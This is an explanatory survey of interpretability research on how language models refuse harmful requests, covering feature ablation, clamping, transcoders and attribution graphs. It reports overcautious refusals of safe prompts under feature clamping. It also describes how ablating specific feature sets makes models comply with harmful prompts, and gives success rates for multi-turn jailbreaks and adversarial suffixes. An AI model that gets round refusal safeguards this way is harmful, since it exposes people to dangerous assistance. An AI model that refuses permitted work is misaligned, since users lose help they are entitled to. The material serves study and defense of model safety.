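Safety classifiers are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They can mistake broken text for harmful text, and interventions often produce broken text. Luo and colleagues therefore counted a response as harmful compliance only if the classifier Llama Guard labeled it unsafe and it passed an automatic coherence check, which looked for problems such as very short responses and repeated phrases. One person then read 101 of the outputs. All 30 sampled responses labeled unsafe but incoherent were degenerate text, and 25 of the 30 labeled unsafe and coherent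 after feature ablation were actually harmful compliance.

Even with the coherence check, the measured rate of harmful compliance on the small model Gemma-2-2B depended heavily on the classifier. After one large ablation, the rate was 47.7% using the check with Llama Guard, but 0.8% using it with the HarmBench classifier, which judges whether a response does what the user asked for. The two classifiers agreed about as often as chance would predict. They agreed much better on the larger models, so the problem seems to lie in the outputs of the damaged small model.

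Finally, the researcher has to test abilities unrelated to refusal, preferably more than one, because ablation can damage one ability while barely affecting another. When Luo and colleagues ablated random features in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K fell from 70% to 38%, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed near 68%.

A test can meet all these standards without settling whether the chosen features explain refusal better than the refusal direction does. When Luo and colleagues applied both interventions to the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, with equally large changes in activations, the direction produced harmful compliance on 50% of prompts and the features on 21%. So the features contribute to this model's refusals, but they leave much of the direction's effect unexplained. In an earlier comparison, the features had produced more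 harmful compliance than the direction for the same total change in activations, but the direction was spread over every layer while the feature ablation acted on one. The features also had a large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, though only against the direction spread over all layers.

### Raising a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues ran an early and fairly thorough test of whether activating a feature is enough to cause refusal, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and they collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each feature to a high value on 250 prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

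For the main tests, they clamped this feature at two strengths and compared the results with those from the unmodified model and from the model given a system prompt asking it to be responsible. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Unmodified | System prompt | Moderate clamp | Strong clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded (Crescendo) | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
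| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

In Crescendo, another language model starts with harmless questions and builds up to a harmful request over at most ten turns. XSTest's safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?"

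The feature generalized from Molotov cocktails to other harms and to jailbreaks spread over a conversation. But under the strong clamp, the model also refused more than two thirds of Wild Guard's safe prompts.

The drop in benchmark scores is more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmarks. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it became much more likely to answer C. The SAE's reconstructions alone did not cause the drop. When the model ran on them without any clamping, MMLU fell by only about two points and the mathematics score rose slightly.

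Clamping a feature for Western philosophy lowered some scores even more than clamping the refusal feature did. The model brought philosophy into unrelated answers, and in one it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that much of the drop comes from forcing a feature to a high value on every token, whatever the feature represents.

Clamping a second feature also increased refusals, to 79% of Wild Guard's unsafe prompts, and did much less harm to mathematics (77% correct). Weakly clamping both features reduced the success rate of adversarial suffixes (strings optimized to make a model start complying) from 54% to 8%, while the MMLU score fell by less than five points and the mathematics score did not fall. At least for this type of attack, the defense therefore doesn't require the large performance losses in the table.

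Their results on Llama-3.1-8B show why refusal rates should be measured alongside general ability. With the feature clamped at one strong setting, the model "refused" 91% of unsafe prompts but scored 3.7% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would score 25%. It could no longer give usable answers to multiple-choice questions, so the high refusal rate is weak evidence that the feature represents refusal.

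These experiments increase feature activations, so they provide evidence about whether a feature is sufficient to cause refusal. They also show that at least two features can increase refusals in the same model, which makes it less likely that either one is necessary.

### Predicting side effects before intervening

O'Brien and colleagues discovered the side effects by steering the model and running the benchmarks. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to forecast side effects from statistics that are available before any steering. The reasoning starts from a linear approximation. If we add a small amount $\alpha$ of a feature's direction $d$ to the activation $h$, the activity $u_j$ of a later feature changes by roughly

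$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h u_j \cdot d$$

The activation of every later feature that is sensitive to the direction $d$ will change. We might therefore expect more side effects from intervening on a feature whose direction is close to those of many other features, or which is often active alongside them.

Duan used Wikipedia text to measure two kinds of side effect for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how consistently steering changes the output across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of later features whose activations change, relative to the size of the effect on the output. A regression on the statistics computed in advance predicted both measures better than a feature's frequency or typical activation did.

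The practical test was to rank new features by how cleanly they were predicted to steer, then steer with them on new text. In GPT-2 small, the top-ranked features were more stable and had less collateral spread than the bottom-ranked ones. In Pythia-70M they were only more stable. In Llama-3.1-8B they had about a quarter less collateral spread but were no more stable, and in Gemma-2-2B the only improvement was a small reduction in collateral spread. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so a screening rule fitted to one model can't simply be reused on another.

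Duan didn't measure refusals or benchmark scores. Changing a feature might affect few other features on Wikipedia text and still ruin the model's arithmetic, so this kind of screening can shorten a list of candidates but can't replace checks of the model's abilities.

### Searching for sets on which refusal depends

Testing necessity means ablating features on requests the model refuses. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for small sets of features whose ablation turns a refusal into compliance. They used 861 harmful prompts, the models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses. The search has three stages:

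1. For each prompt, they draw up a pool of features that point along the refusal direction, and enlarge it until ablating the whole pool makes the model comply.
2. They prune the pool. With the pool ablated, they restore a few features at a time and see whether the probability of "I" as the first token changes. Features that make little difference drop out.
3. They use a model of interactions between features to look for others that the first two stages missed.

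After pruning, ablation made Llama comply with 70% of the prompts and Gemma with 33%. As a control, Prakash and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen active features. Llama then complied with no prompts and Gemma with five, so the effect depends on which features are ablated.

The pruned sets are still hard to interpret as an explanation of refusal. Across all prompts, they contain 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Some features have labels about harm or violence, but many more have labels about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the labels may be poor or that these features encode general grammatical structure.

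The ablations also made Llama worse at predicting ordinary text. On samples from the Pile, its loss rose from 2.46 to 3.35, whereas removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. The typical probability the model gave to the correct next token therefore fell by a factor of about 2.4, though Prakash and colleagues call the increase in loss slight. The Llama sets therefore contain features with substantial effects besides refusal. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55.

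### Features that stay dormant

Many of the features that survived pruning, 77 for Llama and 1,656 for Gemma, were not active on the prompts in question. Ablating an inactive feature subtracts zero, so leaving these features out should have changed nothing. But when Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features, the number of prompts on which the model complied fell from about 600 to 372 for Llama and from about 280 to 103 for Gemma.

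Their explanation is that ablating the active features causes dormant ones in later layers to switch on and restore the refusal. Researchers call this kind of self-repair the hydra effect. The pruning stage could find the dormant features because it ran with the rest of the pool ablated, which had switched them on.

A small example shows how this affects tests of single features. Suppose feature A has an activation of 3 on a harmful request, and feature B has an activation of 3 only if A is missing. Let the log-odds of complying be 1 − A − B.

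| Ablated | A | B | Log-odds of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| A only | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| B only | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Refusal depends entirely on features A and B, but ablating them one at a time would make each seem irrelevant. Attribution patching also misses B. Because B is inactive on both the harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart, the change in its activity is zero, which makes its score zero.

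Ablating features one at a time therefore misses some causes. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-9B, ablating the feature most closely tied to refusal produced harmful compliance on at most 4% of prompts, and the average over the top-ranked features was below 0.2%. Ablating the large set together raised compliance to 22%. Backup features could explain the gap, but so could many small contributions that add up. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to record what the remaining features do after each ablation.

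Prakash and colleagues found that on Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on formatting tokens once the active set was removed, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. On Gemma, they became active on a wider range of tokens. When the researchers clamped dormant features to positive values on harmless questions, Gemma began to refuse, in one case with "Meditation is illegal and I will not answer your question". Llama mostly produced broken sentences, some containing "no".

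The Gemma result is good evidence that some of these features can produce refusals. The Llama result is harder to interpret because the opening marker comes before the user's request. These models only pass information forwards, so the features active at that position can't depend on what the user asked. The marker is also one of the tokens with abnormally large activations, on which SAEs are often unreliable. Features that switch on there could be part of a general tendency to refuse, or their effect on refusal could just be a side effect of disturbing an unusual activation.

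### Modelling interactions between features

A linear probe gives each feature one weight, so it can't represent a case where a feature matters only if another is absent. In the third stage of the search, Prakash and colleagues used a factorization machine, which adds a term for every pair of features:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \cdot v_j)\, x_i x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score for whether the prompt is harmful. The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. A separate weight for each pair of features would be unmanageable, since 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs. The machine instead learns a short vector $v_i$ for each feature and uses the product of two vectors as the weight of the pair. The researchers then looked for new features whose vectors resembled those of features already in the pruned sets.

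Ablating only the new features made Llama comply with 330 of the 372 prompts that had flipped when only active features were ablated. It also switched off 12% of the active features in the pruned sets and greatly weakened the others. On Gemma, the same ablation produced compliance on only eight prompts and hardly affected the pruned sets. Prakash and colleagues conclude that refusal is more diffuse in Gemma, with several paths leading to it.

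For comparison, they ranked Llama's features by their weights in a linear probe. Ablating the top-ranked features produced compliance on only 101 prompts, which they take as evidence that refusal features interact non-linearly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the factorization machine's list started from features that had already passed a causal test. The probe and the factorization machine also both learned to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is a different task from predicting what happens after an ablation. The dormant features are better evidence of interaction because they were identified through interventions.

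All these feature sets also depend on the SAE. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so a search with another SAE could return a rather different set even if the model's mechanism is the same.

### A feature that writes the first word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) provides the clearest case of a feature that controls only the opening of a response. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and typically began with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". These refusals concern lack of knowledge rather than harm, and Kazei didn't test whether the same features are involved in refusing harmful requests.

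A probe on the last layer found a direction separating questions the model would decline from those it would answer wrongly. Several SAE features matched this direction, including ones for hedging, official-sounding language, polite requests and apologies, and one for the opening word "As". The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but when Kazei steered with it, the model produced no apologies, even at strengths where the "As" feature had its full effect.

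On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, steering with the "As" feature always made the most likely first token a refusal opening. But only about a third of the full responses were refusals. In the others, the model began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer.

Kazei then left the activations unchanged and forced the response to begin with the opening words. Again, about a third of the responses became refusals. The feature therefore seems to act entirely through the first word, although 30 questions are too few to show that the two rates are equal. Kazei calls this feature the only one in the group that carries the causal effect, but did not run separate causal tests on most of the others.

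Steering against the probe's direction had a larger effect on complete responses. On 30 questions the model had declined, strong steering cut refusals from 100% to 17%, though most of the new responses were wrong answers. It barely changed responses to questions the model had answered correctly. Steering can therefore be effective at preventing refusals even when it is poor at creating them, so running only one of the two tests would be misleading.

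The one-in-three rate does not always hold. On Gemma-2-2B, a very strong push along that model's own refusal direction turned 87% of wrong answers into complete refusals. More moderate pushes turned 30–40% into complete refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions of the same length. Forcing the opening words of a refusal is a useful control in all such experiments, because a feature that represents the decision to refuse should produce more complete refusals than the opening words alone.

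## Building an attribution graph for a refusal

Ablating a feature can show that a refusal depends on it, but not what activated the feature or which later features it acted through. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps for one prompt and one output token. Most of its nodes are active features, and its edges are weighted by how much each node contributes to other nodes and to the token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on an 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues then used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including its refusals.

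### Why tracing needs transcoders

SAE features are hard to trace because SAEs don't model the computation between layers. Suppose one SAE has a bomb feature in layer 5 and another has a harmful-request feature in layer 10. Several MLP layers lie between them, and a feature's effect on an MLP's output depends on the rest of the MLP's input, so no single number captures how much the bomb feature contributes to the harmful-request feature.

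A transcoder gets around this problem by imitating the MLP layer itself. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to produce the MLP's output $y$, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once:

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, a$$

JumpReLU returns a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. As in an SAE, each transcoder feature has an encoder vector for reading the input and a decoder vector for writing the output, and training balances accuracy against sparsity. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

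The transcoder's features can therefore replace the MLP's neurons. Each feature computes a weighted sum, applies a threshold and writes a vector to the residual stream. Any two features are then connected only through other features, the residual stream and attention, with no MLP in between.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

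$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders are useful because models often amplify the same information at several layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early has less relative influence unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each round of amplification, but a cross-layer transcoder can represent all of them with one feature.

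Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks which country goes with Copenhagen. With per-layer transcoders, the graph had a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. On an analogy about capitals, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Short paths are easier to read and less likely to break off because the dictionary lacks a feature for one step.

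Shorter paths can also hide real steps. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so it is a less accurate description of the original model if the model does work this way. Likewise, a refusal graph in which a bomb feature reaches a harmful-request feature in one step may omit several steps that the model takes.

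Cross-layer transcoders also have many more parameters, because each feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. With the same amount of training compute, they found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as per-layer ones on some measures and better on others. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two kinds were about equally good substitutes for the MLP layers in an image model. The cross-layer kind's advantage there was that it makes contributions between layers explicit.

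### An exact copy for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's outputs substituted for those of the MLP layers. It only roughly reproduces the original's behavior. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't raise the match rate.

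One reason for the gap is that errors build up across layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a transcoder matches its MLP) from replacement (how closely the whole substituted model matches the original). A small reconstruction error in one layer changes the input to the next, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good replacement. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token, and still had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

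A copy that disagrees with the original this often can't be used to explain a particular refusal, because it might not refuse. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for the prompt they want to study. They run the original model on that prompt and make two changes to the replacement:

- **They add error nodes.** At every layer and token position, they record the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's, and add it back as a constant.
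- **They freeze attention and normalization.** They take the attention patterns and the normalization denominators from the original run and hold them fixed.

The result is called the local replacement model. On this prompt, its activations and output probabilities exactly match the original model's. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because it would still be exact with a useless dictionary, with the error nodes supplying nearly everything.

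Error nodes have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Refusal-related features were active just before the response, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from. The transcoder had probably learned little about text like this.

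### Why freezing makes the model linear

An attention head at position $t$ adds up information from the current and earlier positions $s$:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

The weights $\alpha_{ts}$, called the attention pattern, determine how much information comes from each position. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. In the original model, the pattern depends on the activations, so doubling $x_s$ can also change $\alpha_{ts}$. With the pattern frozen, doubling $x_s$ doubles its contribution.

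The researcher treats normalization similarly. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, which changes as the stream does. Once the researcher fixes this divisor, the division becomes multiplication by a constant.

When transcoder features replace the MLPs, the only remaining non-linear steps are the features' own thresholds. Before the threshold is applied, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations, the token vectors and the error nodes. A researcher can therefore split this input into a separate contribution from each source, without having to decide how to divide the effect of an interaction between sources.

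The drawback is that the graph doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. It can show that information from "bomb" reached the end of the prompt, but not why a head there attended to "bomb".

### Choosing a token and computing the edges

An attribution graph explains one output token. For refusals by Claude 3.5 Haiku, that token is usually the opening "I", which, as described earlier, is the proxy for the decision to refuse. Explaining a later word in the response requires another graph.

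The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activity times a linear weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

With per-layer transcoders, the weight has three factors, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out:

$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $d_s$ is the source's decoder vector, $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, and the matrix $J$ represents the residual stream and frozen attention heads between them. With a cross-layer transcoder, the weight is a sum of such terms, one for each layer the source writes to before the target reads. For the output token, a vector that measures the token's score replaces $e_t$. Error nodes and token vectors have no activity to multiply by, so each of their edge weights is the dot product of $e_t$ with the node's own vector after it passes through $J$.

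All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Computing them takes one backward pass per target, so the cost grows with the number of active features.

### A toy graph

For example, the bombs feature from the earlier examples has an activity of 3 on the word "bomb" and a decoder vector of (1, 0, 0). A harmful-request feature at the end of the prompt has the encoder vector (1, 0.4, 0). One attention head connects the two positions. It places half of its attention on "bomb" and copies the vector unchanged. The weight between the two features is $0.5 \times (1, 0, 0) \cdot (1, 0.4, 0) = 0.5$, and the edge is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$.

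Suppose an error node contributes another 0.5. The harmful-request feature receives 2.0 in total, and because this exceeds its threshold of 1, its activity is 2. We can choose the weights to the output token "I" freely:

| Source | Edge to harmful-request feature | Edge to "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs feature (activity 3) | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Error node | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Harmful-request feature (activity 2) | none | 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 |
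| Total | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The edges in the last column are direct contributions, and the largest comes from the harmful-request feature. But that feature was active only because of the other two nodes, so we can trace its contribution of 3.0 back to them. The bombs feature supplied 1.5 of its activity, which adds $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ at the output. The error node supplied the other 0.5, which adds 0.75.

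| Source | Direct | Through harmful-request feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs feature | 0.6 | 2.25 | 2.85 |
| Error node | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Total | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

About 71% of the push towards "I" therefore comes from the bombs feature, mostly through the harmful-request feature. The other 29% comes from something we can't interpret. In real graphs, the replacement score is the share of influence that leads back to the words of the prompt rather than to errors. On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, it was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones.

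These contributions describe the run as it happened, and they don't always predict what an ablation would do. For example, ablating the bombs feature lowers the score for "I" from 4.0 to 0.4, while subtracting the feature's contribution of 2.85 would give 1.15. The score drops further because the harmful-request feature then receives only 0.5, which is below its threshold, and switches off.

### Pruning and grouping

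Real graphs are far too large to read. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They replace every edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting table of edges, the influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is

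$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (\text{Id} - N)^{-1} - \text{Id}$$

where $\text{Id}$ is the identity matrix. In the toy graph, the influence on "I" is 0.75 for the harmful-request feature. For the bombs feature it is $0.15 + 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.71$, and for the error node it is 0.29. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that strongly suppresses "I" ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it. A graph of a refusal can thus include features that favour a different response.

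The default thresholds keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% for nodes and 95% for edges. The figures for one acronym prompt show that the choice of thresholds is a matter of judgement. In these figures, completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that the remaining graph accounts for.

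| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even after pruning, the graph for a longer prompt can have hundreds of nodes, many with nearly the same function. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter was relevant, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues merged them into a supernode. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction.

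This grouping is subjective and depends on the prompt and the claim the researchers want to illustrate. Lindsey and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by decoder vector or by connections, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. They did at least choose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

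### Open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can build these graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a single pipeline for finding, displaying, annotating and intervening on circuits of features, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users can also create graphs without installing anything by running the library through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Researchers who use other software can upload their graphs to the site and group the nodes there.

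The first transcoders for circuit-tracer were per-layer. Version 0.2.0 added support for cross-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced the update along with open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Researchers can train new ones with clt-training, which the research group EleutherAI designed for people with few GPUs, or with *CLT-Forge* (2026), which also builds graphs. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder mentioned earlier is especially relevant to refusals because it comes from a chat model.

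Two other tools address gaps in the original method. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a feature-clustering method that reduces the manual work of labelling supernodes. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs from the OpenMOSS project that include attention, which circuit tracing normally freezes.

### Constrained patching

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which might reach the same output as the original model by different steps. Researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

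It isn't obvious how to intervene on a cross-layer feature. The simplest method, adding or subtracting the feature's decoder vector at every layer it writes to while the model runs, can count the same effect twice. In the original model, what happens at layer 3 may be partly a response to what happened at layer 2. A researcher who changes layer 2 and lets layer 3 respond has then already produced part of the change they go on to make at layer 3.

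Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which has three steps:

1. They run the model normally and record the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers and calculate what the recorded MLP outputs in that range would be if the feature had a different activity.
3. They run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range clamped to these values and the attention patterns frozen. After the range, the MLPs compute their outputs as usual.

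Within the range, no MLP's output changes in response to the intervention. This prevents double counting, but it also guarantees that some tests will confirm the prediction. Suppose the bombs feature is in layer 2, the harmful-request feature is in layer 5, and a refusal feature is in layer 9. The researcher lowers the bombs feature from 3 to 0 and ends the range at layer 5.

The harmful-request feature reads a residual stream that differs from the original only by the bombs feature's output, so its input must fall by 1.5, the value of the edge. This would be true even if the transcoder described the original model badly, because the edge and the experiment use the same decoder vector, frozen attention and encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects come "for free".

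The refusal feature may not change as the graph predicts, because the original MLPs between layers 5 and 9 may respond differently to the altered residual stream. A mechanism that the graph missed may overwhelm the predicted effect, or the original model may not use the path through the harmful-request feature at all. The model's output may differ from the prediction for the same reasons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the output as the most important evidence.

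The interventions also involve choices that make success more likely. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect on the output. Clamping a group of features to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so both they and Lindsey and colleagues usually clamp it to a negative multiple of its normal activity. They suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

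### Bleach and ammonia

In the most complete example of a traced refusal, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will write an advertisement for cleaning with either substance alone, so neither word is enough to cause the refusal. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas. To refuse for that reason, the model has to combine the two words with a fact about chemistry that the prompt doesn't mention.

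Lindsey and colleagues traced the "I" at the start of the refusal and found these groups of features:

| Group | What its features represent |
|---|---|
| Human and Assistant | A person has made a request and the assistant is about to reply |
| Words of the prompt | Cleaning, bleach, ammonia, and cleaning with ammonia |
| Dangers of bleach and ammonia | The risks of mixing these and related products, such as vinegar |
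| Harmful request | A person is asking the assistant for something harmful |
| Refusal | The assistant should refuse |
| Say "I" in refusal | The next word is the "I" that opens a refusal |
| Assistant warning user | The assistant is warning the user about something |

The danger group consists of harm features. It activates the harmful-request features, which activate the refusal features. The refusal features then promote "I" through the group that opens refusals. Lindsey and colleagues describe the boundaries between the last three groups as fuzzy.

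The warning features have mostly negative inputs. The danger features promote them, but the Assistant and refusal features suppress them. A warning would be a reasonable reply to this request. Lindsey and colleagues suspect the model doesn't give one because fine-tuning trained it so strongly to open with "I apologize".

They then suppressed three of the groups, one at a time, and had the model write its most likely response:

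| Group suppressed | Response |
|---|---|
| None | A refusal |
| Dangers of bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and Assistant | An immediate warning |

Suppressing the danger features weakened both the refusal chain and the warning features, and the model complied. It still gave a warning late in its response because the intervention affected only the prompt, so the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in the response could activate the danger features again.

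When the researchers suppressed the harmful-request features instead, the danger features remained active. The model no longer refused straight away, but its response was still about the danger. This is good evidence that recognizing the danger and classifying the request as harmful are separate steps, and that the first can affect the response without the second.

The third result is the least intuitive. When the model no longer represented itself as an assistant answering a human, it wrote "WARNING: DO NOT MIX BLEACH AND AMMONIA!" rather than complying, then described the toxic vapors and advised good ventilation. According to the graph, the Assistant and refusal features had been suppressing the warning features, so the model produced the warning once both were weakened.

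Constrained patching can guarantee some changes inside the model, such as a fall in harmful-request activity when the danger features are suppressed, but it can't guarantee any of the three responses. The responses are also too specific to be the result of general damage to the model, which would be unlikely to produce a coherent advertisement in one case and a coherent warning in another. This partly makes up for the lack of a control with random features. Still, the evidence is one response per intervention to a single prompt, and the researchers had to clamp the feature groups to negative values that the features never reach on their own.

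None of the three interventions tests how "bleach" and "ammonia" together activate the danger features, which is the inference that makes the refusal possible. The evidence for this step is the graph and the fact that the model will advertise either product alone. The graph is weakest here because combining two words at different positions depends on attention, and the method takes the attention patterns as given.

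## How harm features lead to refusal features

In the bleach-and-ammonia graph, features for one particular danger activated harmful-request features, and these activated refusal features. If models generally refuse in this way, there are two stages:

1. Features for particular harms, such as weapons or fraud, activate general harmful-request features.
2. The harmful-request features activate refusal features, which push the output towards declining.

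One graph can't show that this is the usual route, but researchers can test the account's predictions. Raising a harm feature on a harmless request should make the model refuse it. Lowering harm features on a harmful request should weaken the refusal features. The connections between harm features and refusal features should be similar across prompts. A text that mentions something harmful without asking for anything harmful should activate the harm features but not the refusal features.

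### Steering innocent requests into refusals

Daniel Lee, Eric Breck and Andy Arditi tested the first prediction in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*. They worked backwards from the refusal direction $r$ in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Taking the activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt in a middle layer, they measured how far it points along $r$:

$$R = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

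They then computed the gradient of $R$ with respect to the activation $x$ at an earlier layer. This refusal gradient, $\nabla_x R$, is the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises $R$ fastest. The score of an SAE feature with direction $d_i$ is its relative gradient:

$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

In the toy dictionary from earlier, suppose the refusal gradient is $(0.4,\ -0.2,\ 0.1)$. The bombs feature, with direction $(1, 0, 0)$, scores 0.4, and the poetry feature, with direction $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$, scores −0.22. Adding a little of the bombs feature would push the model towards refusing, while adding a little of the poetry feature would push it away from refusing. For real prompts, the researchers added up each feature's scores over all the tokens.

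The formula doesn't include the feature's activity, so a feature that is inactive on the prompt can still rank first. The method therefore finds features that would lead to refusal if active, but these may not be the features that cause the model's actual refusals.

The researchers wrote three requests that they expected to be near the border between compliance and refusal. The model answered all three. They avoided requests that the model already refuses because they suspected $R$ would be saturated on those, leaving little signal in the gradient.

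| Request | Five highest-scoring features |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination, pursuing, military attacks |
| How to run a wet-lab experiment on a new bacteria | Death, infectious disease, medicine, complex causes and effects, apocalypse |
| How to get a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, hiding, quality problems, fakes |

Most of these features suggest a sinister reading of the request. The lowest-scoring features for the hugging request suggest an innocent one, with labels such as social gestures, farewells and greetings.

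Next, the researchers steered the model with one feature at a time. They changed only the activations on the prompt and left the model to write its response without further interference. These are the results for the payment request:

| Direction added | Response |
|---|---|
| None | Advice on contracts and invoices |
| Scams | A refusal to explain how to scam people |
| Hiding | A refusal to give advice on hiding money |
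| Fakes | A refusal to explain how to scam someone |
| Refusal direction $r$ | A refusal to explain how to get the client to pay, which adds that charging for a service is legitimate |

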